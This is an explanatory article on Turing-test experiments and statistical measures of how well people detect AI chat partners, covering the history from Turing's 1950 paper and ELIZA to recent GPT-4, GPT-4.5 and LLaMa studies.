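# Human Detection Rates of AI Conversation Partners as a Measure of AI Progress

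## What is the Turing test, and how did it become an experiment?

The Turing test is an experiment in which a person exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell which is human and which is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the "imitation game". He wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that observation could settle. People have run the test since the 1990s, first as public competitions between chatbots and later as controlled studies with hundreds of participants. The detection rate is the percentage of games in which the questioner correctly identifies the machine. People have long taken a falling detection rate as a sign that AI is advancing, and the rate has now fallen a long way. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) found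 that people picked one AI system as the human more often than they picked the real person.

### The game of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game played by three people, without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a questioner (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is which. A tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, he may reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. B tries to help C. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although saying that she is the woman doesn't help, because A can say the same. They communicate by teleprinter so that C can't use tone of voice to tell A and B apart.

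Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman.

The restriction to text separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and the questioner can neither see nor hear the players, so a machine's appearance and voice don't count against it. The questioner can ask about any subject. In Turing's examples, the questioner asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine in this game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because accuracy would reveal it as a machine.

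Turing was less clear about whom the machine should imitate. Read literally, his paper has the machine take over the man's task of posing as a woman. But later in the paper he gave the part of B to a man, and in a 1952 radio discussion he described a machine that pretends to be a man. Jack Copeland, who introduced the paper in the 2004 collection *The Essential Turing*, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman. In Copeland's view, the man-woman game supplies an error rate to compare with the machine's. Most later experimenters ignored the players' sex and asked only which one was human.

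### A criterion and a forecast

Copeland's point makes Turing's criterion relative to how well people play the game. Suppose that questioners get the man and the woman the wrong way round in 40 games out of 100. A machine then meets the criterion if it causes at least 40 errors in 100 games. If the men were worse at the game and caused only 20 errors, 20 would be enough for the machine too. Researchers therefore have to run the game with people first to find the required figure.

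The famous number comes from elsewhere in the paper, where Turing set out his own beliefs before answering objections. He predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game well enough that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Questioners could still do better against such a machine than by tossing a coin, which would be right 50% of the time.

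Restating "at most 70% right" as "at least 30% wrong" and dropping the words "I believe" turns Turing's forecast into a pass mark. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a press release about a chatbot contest at the Royal Society in London, states that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in a series of five-minute conversations. The contest's organisers, Warwick and Shah, later defended this rule in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015). They conceded that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction, but argued that he set parameters for his game nowhere else. They also cited his 1952 remark that the machine must fool "a considerable portion of a jury" whose members are not experts on machines.

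The 1952 remark is the better part of this defence, because it shows that Turing could imagine a machine passing without fooling everybody, or even most people. But it contains no figure, and the first section of the 1950 paper already sets a standard, the error rate in the man-woman game, which Warwick and Shah ignore when they use 30%. In *Who are you?*, a study of machines that imitate one particular individual, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) treat the five-minute, 70% figure as a prediction separate from the criterion, and they are surely right. The misreading has still spread well beyond computing. *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*, a 2020 medical review, states that a machine passes if it convinces the assessor at least 30% of the time.

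### Judges, witnesses and machines

Later experimenters kept the outline of Turing's game and settled on a few standard roles. The judge, whom Turing and many later authors call the "interrogator", questions the hidden partners and decides which are human. A witness is a hidden partner, human or machine, that tries to be judged human.

In a three-party test, the judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time and says which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge chats with one witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing mainly described the three-party test, but he also mentioned the two-party form. He wrote that the game with player B left out is what examiners call a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

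In a two-party test, as Jones and Bergen point out, judges can compare the witness only with their own idea of how people chat, and they may err by calling every witness human. In a three-party test, judges can compare the machine with a real person, and they know that exactly one of the two is a machine.

The simplest machine still used in Turing tests is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. If a user types "I am worried about my exams," ELIZA scans the sentence for words on a ranked list of keywords and finds "I". It then checks the templates for that keyword and finds one that matches, "I am" followed by anything. It takes the rest of the sentence, changes "my" to "your", and inserts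 the result into a stock frame to produce "How long have you been worried about your exams?" Each template has several frames, and ELIZA cycles through them to avoid repeating itself too soon. When it finds no keyword, it returns to something the user typed earlier or uses a filler such as "Please go on." Nothing in the program represents what an exam is or why someone might worry about it. Researchers today include ELIZA as a weak comparison that attentive judges should identify as a machine.

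Large language models made the test interesting again. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing a fragment at a time, so they compose their replies rather than picking them from a list. What a model writes depends heavily on its prompt, the written instructions it receives along with the conversation so far. A persona prompt gives the model a character and a typing style to imitate. In their plainer prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added some background about the game and recent news. Their persona prompt also described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang, which made a large difference to how often judges chose the model as the human.

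### From thought experiment to contest

In his paper, Turing imagines a reader asking about the game, "Why not try the experiment straight away?" The reader thinks it would be easy to recruit interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right. Turing's short answer is that he is asking whether there are *imaginable* computers that would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

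The historian of computing Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, takes this as a sign that Turing's paper presents a thought experiment, which also explains why the details of the game change from one section to the next. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, read it similarly, as a statement of what the field was trying to achieve, and according to Gonçalves they never contemplated holding a practical test. But Gonçalves also quotes Turing's admission that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described".

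Gonçalves blames what came next on Weizenbaum, who in 1966 called his work with ELIZA a "striking form of Turing's test". Turing had wondered whether a machine could learn enough to hold its own in conversation, whereas Weizenbaum wanted to see how little machinery it takes before people credit a computer with intelligence. Gonçalves also argues that Turing excluded any machine that engineers had built specifically to pass. He reads a passage of the 1950 paper as saying that a machine's human-like fallibility should come from learning and not from special coaching. He cites a 1951 lecture as well, in which Turing said that it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form intended beforehand. Another passage of the 1950 paper fits this interpretation badly, because Turing describes a machine that makes deliberate arithmetic mistakes as "programmed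 for playing the game" and shows no unease about it. The question still matters because a strict ban on machines prepared for the test might also disqualify a language model under a persona prompt.

In the decades that followed, a few researchers tried something close to the game. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues gave other psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with real patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. The psychiatrists told the patients from the program in about 52% of cases, roughly what they would get by guessing. But they would expect odd answers from a patient with this illness.

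Regular contests began in November 1991 with the Loebner Prize, an annual competition funded by the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner. Judges conversed with programs and with hidden people. At first, each conversation had to stay on a single topic, which removed most of the freedom Turing had given the questioner. The organisers lifted this rule in 1995. The time allowed ranged from five minutes in 2003 to more than twenty between 2004 and 2007. Each year a bronze medal went to the program that the judges found most human. A program could therefore win even if it seemed much less human than the people did. The silver prize, for text conversation, and the gold, which added sound and images, were still unclaimed when the competition ended in 2019.

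The first three winners were versions of PC Therapist, an ELIZA-style program written by Joseph Weintraub, a psychology graduate turned programmer. In 1991 it convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. Gonçalves recounts that in 1995 Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize, save himself some money".

The best-known contestant of this kind is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that a small team of programmers in Saint Petersburg began in 2001. It presents itself as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine who speaks English as a second language, which also excuses clumsy grammar. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, told the University of Reading that the character can claim to know anything, but his age makes it perfectly reasonable that he does not know everything. The program convinced 29% of the judges at a contest at Bletchley Park in June 2012. Two years later, at the Royal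 Society, it convinced ten judges out of thirty, or 33%, and the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The two results differ by about one judge in thirty, with the supposed pass mark between them, and PC Therapist had already cleared that mark in 1991.

In one transcript, a judge asked the program how heavy it was. It replied that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose such things, and then asked where the judge came from. Because the program was posing as a thirteen-year-old boy, an evasion that would look suspicious from an adult could pass as cheek. According to Warwick and Shah, this judge was an expert on machines and robotics, but still marked the program as human, along with the real man in the other window (the score sheet allowed a separate verdict on each). Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, was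 among the AI researchers who disputed that the program had passed the test, largely because they took the test to be about human-level intelligence.

Despite that record, people who track AI progress stayed interested in the Turing test because the usual alternative has a weakness of its own. Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Jones and Bergen note the standing worry that a high score may reflect memorised answers or shortcuts. If the questions, or close copies of them, appear in the text a model learned from, the score is weak evidence of how well the model can handle new ones. In a Turing test, the judge makes up the next question after reading the last reply, so there is no answer key to memorise. The judge can also change the subject or press on a weak spot, and a different judge will think of different questions.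 But a Turing test takes more effort to run than a benchmark, because every game needs two people as well as a machine, and the outcome depends on what both people believe is typical of humans.

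## How is a detection rate computed, and what counts as passing?

The verdict from a single game is weak evidence about a machine, because the judge may have guessed or the human witness may have been unusually dull. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) therefore treats the game as a statistical test, based on how often many judges are wrong. Experimenters count the verdicts from many games and compare the result with a standard. Choosing the standard is harder, because 50% means different things in three-party and two-party tests.

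### Counting the verdicts

In a three-party test, the detection rate is the share of verdicts that are right. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, so the two rates add up to 100%. When Jones and Bergen gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 their persona prompt, judges picked it over the real person in 185 of 254 games, for a win rate of 72.8% and a detection rate of 27.2%.

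In a two-party test, judges meet people and machines in separate games, so people and machines have separate pass rates. A witness's pass rate is the share of games in which the judge calls it human, and a machine's detection rate is 100% minus its pass rate. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, report that judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of 100 games, which makes its detection rate 46%. The judges called real people human in 67% of 101 games, and the 54% is hard to interpret without this human baseline.

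If the experimenters secretly replaced the machine with another person, the judge in a three-party test would be choosing between two people. Over many games, the replacement would be picked as the human about half the time, whatever judges believe about how people chat, so a perfect imitation of people scores 50%. In the two-party test, a perfect imitation scores about 67%, because judges called real people human about 67% of the time. A pass rate of 50% in that test means only that judges were evenly split about the machine, and how they split depends partly on how suspicious they are.

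### Separating skill from suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a judge's skill from their bias towards one answer. The theory assumes that the judge's impression of how human a witness seems can be represented as a number, which varies from game to game. In the simplest version, the numbers for people and for machines form two bell curves of equal width. In a two-party test, the judge answers "human" when the number exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. A suspicious judge has a high cut-off and calls fewer witnesses of either kind human. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and it stays the same when the cut-off moves.

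For a two-party test the formula is

d' = z(human baseline) − z(pass rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For GPT-4, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.54) is 0.10, which gives a d' of 0.34. ELIZA had a pass rate of 22% in the same experiment, and its d' was 1.21. GPT-4 was much harder to tell from people than ELIZA was, but the estimate is still above zero, although judges were "at chance" on GPT-4 by the usual 50% standard.

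The same d' of 0.34 can produce very different pass rates. If judges had called 80% of real people human, GPT-4's predicted pass rate would be 69%. If they had been more suspicious and called only 50% of real people human, it would be 37%. GPT-4 would pass the 50% mark only with the more trusting judges, even though both groups are equally able to tell it from a person.

With about 100 games per witness, however, the 95% interval for GPT-4's d' runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.69. Jones and Bergen report a clearer difference between people and GPT-4, with a test statistic of 2.42 and a p-value of 0.017 (the probability of a difference at least this large if no true difference existed). But the counts behind their percentages, 68 of 101 for people and 54 of 100 for GPT-4, give a statistic of 1.93 and a p-value of about 0.054. Their published statistic matches the one for people and GPT-3.5, an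 older model that judges called human in about half of its games.

An earlier, larger online experiment by Jones and Bergen gives stronger evidence of this. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the best GPT-4 prompt had a pass rate of 49.7% in 855 games, while the human baseline was 66% in 793 games. These rates give a d' of 0.42, with an interval of about 0.30 to 0.54, so judges could tell this model from people to some extent, even though they called it human about half the time.

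In a three-party test, the judge has no need of a cut-off and simply picks the witness who seems more human. Both impressions vary, so the difference between them varies more than either does alone, by a factor of √2. This gives a different formula:

d' = √2 · z(proportion correct)

We can use d' to convert between two-party and three-party results. GPT-4's d' of 0.34 corresponds to judges picking the right witness about 60% of the time, so we would expect a model with its 54% two-party pass rate to win only about 40% of three-party games. The conversion is rough, but it was fairly accurate for ELIZA. From ELIZA's two-party d', we would expect judges to identify it in about 80% of three-party games, and they did so in 102 of 133 games (77%) in the later experiment.

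GPT-4.5's win rate was 72.8%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 78%. Judges were therefore correct 27.2% of the time, which gives a d' of √2 × z(0.272), or about −0.86. The negative value means that the judges separated the model from people but reversed the labels, so swapping their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time. If they couldn't separate the two, d' would have been near zero.

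Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *Beyond pass or fail*, where GPT-4 judged pairs of written answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4. When asked to pick the human's answer, GPT-4 had a d' of −1.11. It treated longer answers as human, but the longer answers tended to be the machine's. Even a d' of zero would not prove that two sets of texts are alike, since judges can miss a real difference.

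### Other ways to score the same verdicts

Some researchers prefer a single number that doesn't rely on bell curves. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), a study of Turing-like tests in language and vision, averages the share of people whom judges call human and the share of machines they call machines. For GPT-4 in the two-party test, this "imitation detectability" is (0.67 + 0.46) / 2, or 0.565. The paper gives the range as 0.5, for a good imitator, to 1.0, for a poor one, but the score can fall below 0.5 if judges are wrong more often than right.

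Sociologists who run imitation games between social groups use the identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) used it for a three-party test in Finnish and counted a verdict as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. The 36 judges gave 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. Recoding unsure verdicts as undecided keeps lucky guesses out of the score but discards any information in a hesitant choice. A ratio near zero could come from judges who were all unsure or from confident judges who were right half the time, so the three counts are worth reading too.

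The table shows each score for the two worked examples. The two-party identification ratio assumes equal numbers of human and machine games and no undecided verdicts.

| Score | Value for a perfect imitation | GPT-4, two-party | GPT-4.5, three-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Two-party: 100% minus the human baseline; three-party: 50% | 46% | 27.2% |
| Pass rate or win rate | Two-party: the human baseline; three-party: 50% | 54% | 72.8% |
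| Imitation detectability | 0.5 | 0.565 | 0.272 |
| Identification ratio | 0 | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| d' | 0 | 0.34 | −0.86 |

### Rival pass marks

GPT-4's 54% easily clears the 30% mark that some people derive from Turing's forecast, but so does almost any competent chatbot, and ELIZA falls only eight percentage points short. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), a proposal in which machines also act as judges, calls 30% too low. It requires 50% when the judge compares two partners. When the judge has only one partner, it requires that no judge identify the machine, though it says fooling 90% of judges might be enough. Real people would fail even the 90% standard, since judges in the 2024 experiment took a third of them for machines.

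Jones and Bergen use 50% for the two-party test as well, reasoning that judges are then no better than chance at identifying the machine. This is a practical measure of how likely people are to notice if their partner is GPT-4. But they had pointed out in 2023 that a silent witness could also reach 50% if judges guessed.

The human baseline is a stricter standard than 50% whenever judges correctly identify people more than half the time, and it is closer to what "indistinguishable" means. Jones and Bergen worry that it is unfair to machines, which have to deceive judges while people only have to be honest. That may be relevant to how impressive a pass would be, but not to whether judges can tell the two apart. The more serious problem is that the baseline varies. Some human witnesses in their online game pretended to be machines for fun, which lowers the baseline and makes it easier for a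 model to reach. Judges who think highly of AI will also suspect more real people of being machines. A baseline from one experiment is therefore a poor standard for another.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a detection rate below 50% shows that the experimenters did something wrong, because a machine should never outperform people at being human. They apply this argument to GPT-4's two-party result, but it doesn't work there. A perfect imitation would have been judged human 67% of the time in that test, and GPT-4's 54 games out of 100 is within sampling error of 50% anyway.

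The argument has more force in a three-party test, where a perfect imitation of people does score 50%. Even so, a machine can match judges' idea of a human better than most people do, and a well-run experiment would then report a win rate above 50%. Whether that is a pass depends on the criterion. *Normality and the Turing Test* insists that Turing's test is about indistinguishability, not misidentification, and by that standard a win rate of 73% fails because it is too far above 50%. Jones and Bergen concede that such a model has failed in one sense, but reply that real people would also differ in how often judges picked them. I think the concession matters more than the reply, at least for scoring, because GPT-4.5's result supports only the claim that judges can't identify the machine, not that they can't tell it apart from a person.

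### Passing by finding nothing

Most claims of a pass rest on a null result. The experimenters test whether the detection rate differs from chance, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that judges can't tell the AI from a human. But a study can miss a real difference because it has too few games or because the judges weren't paying attention. A poorly run study is therefore more likely to produce a pass than a careful one.

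The number of games needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose that judges are really right in a proportion p of three-party games, and that the experimenters want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of a significant result at the usual 5% level. The required number of games is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

Distinguishing judges' accuracy from chance takes about 780 games if they are right 55% of the time, about 195 if they are right 60% of the time, and about 47 if they are right 70% of the time. Halving the difference between their accuracy and chance roughly quadruples the number of games needed.

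Segersven and Henttonen's study had 36 games. They decided in advance that the model, ChatGPT 5.2, would pass if the final identification ratio didn't differ significantly from zero. It didn't (p = 0.865), so they declared a pass. But the 95% interval around their ratio of 0.03 runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If the undecided verdicts are split evenly, this corresponds to judges being right between 35% and 68% of the time. If the true figure were 60%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five, and the model would pass the rest of the time. The result is therefore compatible both with a model that Finns can't detect and with one that they detect fairly often.

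A small sample can show that a model fails, even if it is too small for a precise estimate of the detection rate. Rahimov and colleagues describe an experiment by Restrepo Echavarría in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games, and they object that ten games are too few. But judges who were only guessing would be right in nine or more games about 1% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence that these judges could spot the machine. Five correct verdicts out of ten would have been no real evidence that they couldn't.

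### Guarding against an empty pass

One safeguard against inattentive judges is to include a weak system they should easily identify as a machine. In their 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing only if its pass rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was. ELIZA's rate was 22%, far below that mark. Judges who called GPT-4 human also reported an average confidence of 73%, which suggests they weren't guessing. The control rules out inattentive judges, but it can't show that the study would catch a subtler difference, because ELIZA is so easy to identify. With 100 games, experimenters are almost certain to detect that a true rate of 22% differs from 50%, but they have only about an even chance of detecting a difference if the true rate is 40% or 60%.

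Equivalence testing addresses this. The experimenters fix a margin in advance, for example five percentage points either side of 50%, and claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside it. With too few games, the interval is too wide and the claim fails, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says that judges can't tell the model from a human. With a five-point margin, a model whose true rate is exactly 50% needs about 860 games to have an 80% chance of passing.

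The GPT-4 prompt with 855 games would meet this standard, since its interval runs from about 47% to 52.5%. But that was a two-party test, so the result shows only that judges were evenly split about the model. Showing that judges couldn't tell the model from people would require its interval to fall within a margin around the human baseline of 66%, and the interval is well below that.

In 2023, Jones and Bergen suggested the more demanding remedy of requiring the machine to beat chance or the human baseline. Collecting too little data then makes a pass harder. GPT-4.5 beats chance in the three-party test, with 185 wins in 254 games and a test statistic of about 7.3, so its pass cannot be attributed to a lack of data. But the requirement rewards misidentification, and a perfect imitation would fail it because it would only match chance or the human baseline.

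All these calculations assume that games are independent, but games played by the same judge may not be. Four verdicts from one gullible person carry less information than four verdicts from different people. If each judge plays m games and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge, the effective number of games is roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With 400 verdicts from 100 judges and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 308. Judges may also change as they play more games. In the 2023 experiment their accuracy improved with practice, and Rahimov and colleagues worry that a judge who catches one machine will expect the next to behave the same way.

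The simplest solution is to have each judge play one game, as in the 2024 experiment. Researchers can also give each judge a single averaged score, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. In the three-party experiment, each judge played four games but met the persona-prompted GPT-4.5 only once, so its 254 verdicts come from different people. If we keep only each judge's first game from the 2023 experiment, the best GPT-4 prompt passes in 51% of 709 games, compared with 63% of 308 for people. The d' drops from 0.42 to 0.31, with an interval of about 0.14 to 0.48, so judges could still tell the model from people.

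Recomputing the tests from the published counts can also resolve inconsistencies in a paper. Jones and Bergen report that Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the persona prompt, won 49 of 108 games with undergraduates. They give the test statistic as −0.961 in one place and −0.193 in another. Recalculating from the counts gives −0.96, with a two-sided p-value of 0.34. Their conclusion that the undergraduates were not reliably better than chance still holds, but with only 108 games the evidence for it is weak.

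Adding the participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, brings LLaMa to 139 wins in 247 games, or 56.3%. The usual approximation gives a p-value of 0.049, while an exact calculation gives about 0.056. At the 0.05 threshold, LLaMa therefore counts as more convincing than people by the first method and indistinguishable from them by the second. In a later run with 15-minute games, it won 84 of 151, almost the same rate. All 398 games together give a p-value of about 0.02. I wouldn't rely heavily on that result, because the games were pooled after the fact and had two different time limits, but it suggests that LLaMa's 5-minute result counted as a "tie" partly because there were too few games to detect a difference.

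The pooled 56.3% also combines two groups with different results. Prolific participants picked LLaMa as the human in 65% of games, and undergraduates did so in 45%. If the groups had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would occur in only about two of every thousand experiments. The corresponding d' is about −0.53 for the Prolific participants and 0.16 for the undergraduates.

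## How often do people recognise a machine when they chat with one partner at a time?

The first large experiments with language models used the two-party test, mainly because a game against a machine needs only one person online. The main results appeared between 2023 and 2025 and concern GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. These results are now mostly a historical record of how quickly machines caught up with people in short chats.

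### Two minutes with a stranger

In spring 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month and made over 10 million guesses. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that players were right in 68% of games overall, 60% when the partner was a bot and 73% when it was a person. Bots therefore passed as human in 40% of their games, against a human baseline of 73%. ZDNET's *The 'Human or not' game is over* gives the same percentages for the whole run of the game, which drew over 2 million players and 15 million conversations.

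The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2, and each had a persona. One was Maria, a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who misspells words and refuses to answer factual questions. Another was Moses, who wants company on his journey to the promised land and insists that he never had horns. The developers gave some bots local news and weather, slowed their replies to human typing speed, and had some of them leave the chat when a player offended them. The 60% is an average over all these characters, and some may have been much harder to recognise than others.

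With 10 million guesses, random error is negligible, but the rules of the game limit what we can conclude from the figures. Players had 20 seconds to write each message, with a maximum of 100 characters, so each side usually sent only four or five messages in the two-minute chat. When two people were paired, each was judging the other. Jones and Bergen object that players therefore spent part of their time trying to show that they were human. They also point out that the game included no weak system, such as ELIZA, to reveal careless players.

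It is also unclear how often players met a bot. Jannai and colleagues write that players knew they would be talking to AI at least half the time. But the rates of correct guesses, 60% with bots and 73% with humans, average out to the overall 68% only if bots took part in about 38% of games. Even allowing for rounding, that share can't exceed about 46%.

### GPT-4 on a public website

In Jones and Bergen's public experiment of 2023, a judge asked questions and a witness tried to seem human. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and messages were limited to 300 characters. The researchers recruited players through social media, and 1,979 people completed 6,845 games. The researchers discarded 2,104 games in which the judge's last three partners had all been machines, because players had told them that a run of machines led them to expect another. These runs often occurred because nobody else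 was online.

The researchers built 45 AI witnesses, each with a different combination of model, prompt and a setting for how much its wording varied. The software gave more games to the witnesses that did well. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on the prompt, compared with 66% for people. GPT-3.5 reached only 20% with its best prompt, slightly less than ELIZA's 22%. Some judges apparently thought ELIZA was too bad to be a current AI.

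With a prompt taken from Human or Not, GPT-4 passed in 21% of 43 games (95% interval about 11% to 35%), below the 40% that AI21's bots had averaged. The longer chats and separate roles may have made bots easier to catch, but one prompt out of many is weak evidence for this.

GPT-4's best score also rose while the study was under way. Jones and Bergen reported a pass rate of 41% for the best GPT-4 prompt in the first version of their paper, from October 2023, and 49.7% when they presented the work at a conference in June 2024. A small edit to the prompt could make a large difference. The winning prompt was a light revision of one that had reached 39%, changed mainly by telling the model to be less informal. Picking the best of 45 witnesses usually overstates how good the winner is, because luck helps decide which one comes first. But this winner had played 855 games, which leaves little room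 for luck, and it did about as well when the researchers tested it again.

### The controlled experiment

For the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen published their hypotheses in advance and paid participants from Prolific. They randomly assigned 500 people to be a human witness or to judge one of four kinds of witness, and excluded anyone who had used the website before. They also tried to remove timing clues by delaying each AI message by one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 30-character reply took at least about ten seconds. For the same reason, judges waited about as long for a machine partner as for a human one.

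Most pass rates were nearly the same in the public game and the controlled experiment. People passed 66% of the time in the game and 67% in the experiment, ELIZA passed 22% of the time in both, and GPT-4's rate was 49.7% in the game and 54% in the experiment. The results could easily have differed, because players of a public game choose to take part, may have a special interest in AI, have no financial reason to try hard, and can practise. Players who knew more about language models were more accurate in the public game, but such knowledge made no measurable difference in the experiment.

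GPT-3.5 is the exception. It passed in 14% of 28 public games but in about 50% of 101 controlled ones, a difference too large to put down to chance. Players' practice can't easily explain it, because public players who met GPT-3.5 in their first game called it human only 16% of the time, though there were just 19 of them. The researchers lightly revised the prompt between the two sets of games, and the model version may also have changed, so the cause is uncertain.

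Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5, but they found no significant difference. With about 100 games per model, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for GPT-4.

### GPT-4o and the students

Jones, Bergen and their colleagues added a replication with undergraduates to the version of the 2024 paper published in June 2025. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. With the same basic prompt, it had a pass rate of 77%, compared with 71% for people. No model in their earlier two-party experiments had scored above the human baseline.

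*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports that 111 students played 616 games for course credit with people, ELIZA, and GPT-4o under nine prompts. No student was supposed to meet the same AI witness twice, so the 77% should rest on at most 111 games. Even with that many, the six-point lead over people is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be chance and is weak evidence that the model does better than people.

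The students were right 60% of the time across all the AI witnesses, the same figure as in Human or Not two years earlier. The students' average includes ELIZA and several weak prompts, so the matching figures don't show that machines had made no progress. A pass rate pooled over many witnesses depends heavily on which ones the researchers include.

Rathi and colleagues also had 50 other students read transcripts of these games and give their own verdicts, 2,500 in total. The readers were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the students who had asked the questions, and the difference was not significant. Being able to ask follow-up questions, which Turing likened to an oral examination, therefore seems to have helped the judges little. The readers called GPT-4o human in 84% of verdicts when it had the best prompt, significantly more often than they called real people human. When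 its prompt only told it to persuade the judge that it was human, the rate was 30%.

The table compares the four experiments using the best or only GPT-4 or GPT-4o result from each, except for Human or Not, where the figure covers all the bots.

| Experiment | Judges | Time limit | Machine pass rate | Human baseline | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | Public players | 2 minutes | 40% | 73% | 0.87 |
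| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | Public players | 5 minutes | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% | 0.42 |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Paid participants | 5 minutes | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% | 0.34 |
| Jones, Bergen and their colleagues, 2025 | Undergraduates | 5 minutes | 77% (GPT-4o) | 71% | −0.19 |

Judges' sensitivity falls from each row to the next, but the models, prompts and judges also changed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for instance, the judges changed from paid adults to students, so the table can't show how much of the drop in sensitivity came from the model.

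### People who fail the test

In these experiments judges mistook between 27% and 34% of real people for machines. Many people don't chat the way judges expect a person to. One judge in the 2024 experiment was 100% confident that a human witness was an AI, because the replies were slow and the witness wouldn't say where they grew up. A student was just as sure that someone who claimed to have brought chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner was an AI. In the 2024 experiment, more confident judges were more accurate when the witness was ELIZA but less accurate when the witness was a person.

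In Human or Not, partners recognised very polite players as human 69% of the time and rude or vulgar players 87% of the time.

Some players of Human or Not also pretended to be bots, as in Jones and Bergen's public game. AI21 never told players what their partner had guessed, partly to avoid encouraging this. The evidence is mixed on whether pretence explains much of the low human baseline. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, partners recognised 75% of the players who used phrases like "As an AI language model", slightly more than the usual 73%. The players most often mistaken for bots reused replies that real bots had given them in earlier games. Pretence also helped the actual bots, because players often took a bot that wrote nonsense for a human doing a bad impression of one.

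The baseline was no higher among Prolific participants, who were paid to take part and told to seem human. Jones and Bergen think the baseline mostly reflects how capable judges think AI is, so it should fall as machines improve. It shows no clear fall across these four experiments (73%, 66%, 67% and 71%), though the judges and rules differ too much for a fair test. In the group chats of *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants labelled real people as AI in 245 of 887 judgments, or 28%, even though they could answer "not sure".

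### What judges don't know about the odds

A judge's verdict should depend on how common machines are as well as on the conversation. In the 2024 experiment, about three in four judges met a machine, but the researchers told them only that their partner would be a human or an AI. The judges answered "human" in about 48% of games, roughly as expected if they assumed even odds of meeting a machine. Across all four kinds of partner, they were right about 60% of the time. A judge who always answered "AI" would have been right about 75% of the time.

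If the judges had known what proportion of the witnesses were human, they would probably have called fewer of them human, and the pass rates of GPT-4 and of people would both have dropped. The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because random assignment meant that both groups of judges started with similar expectations.

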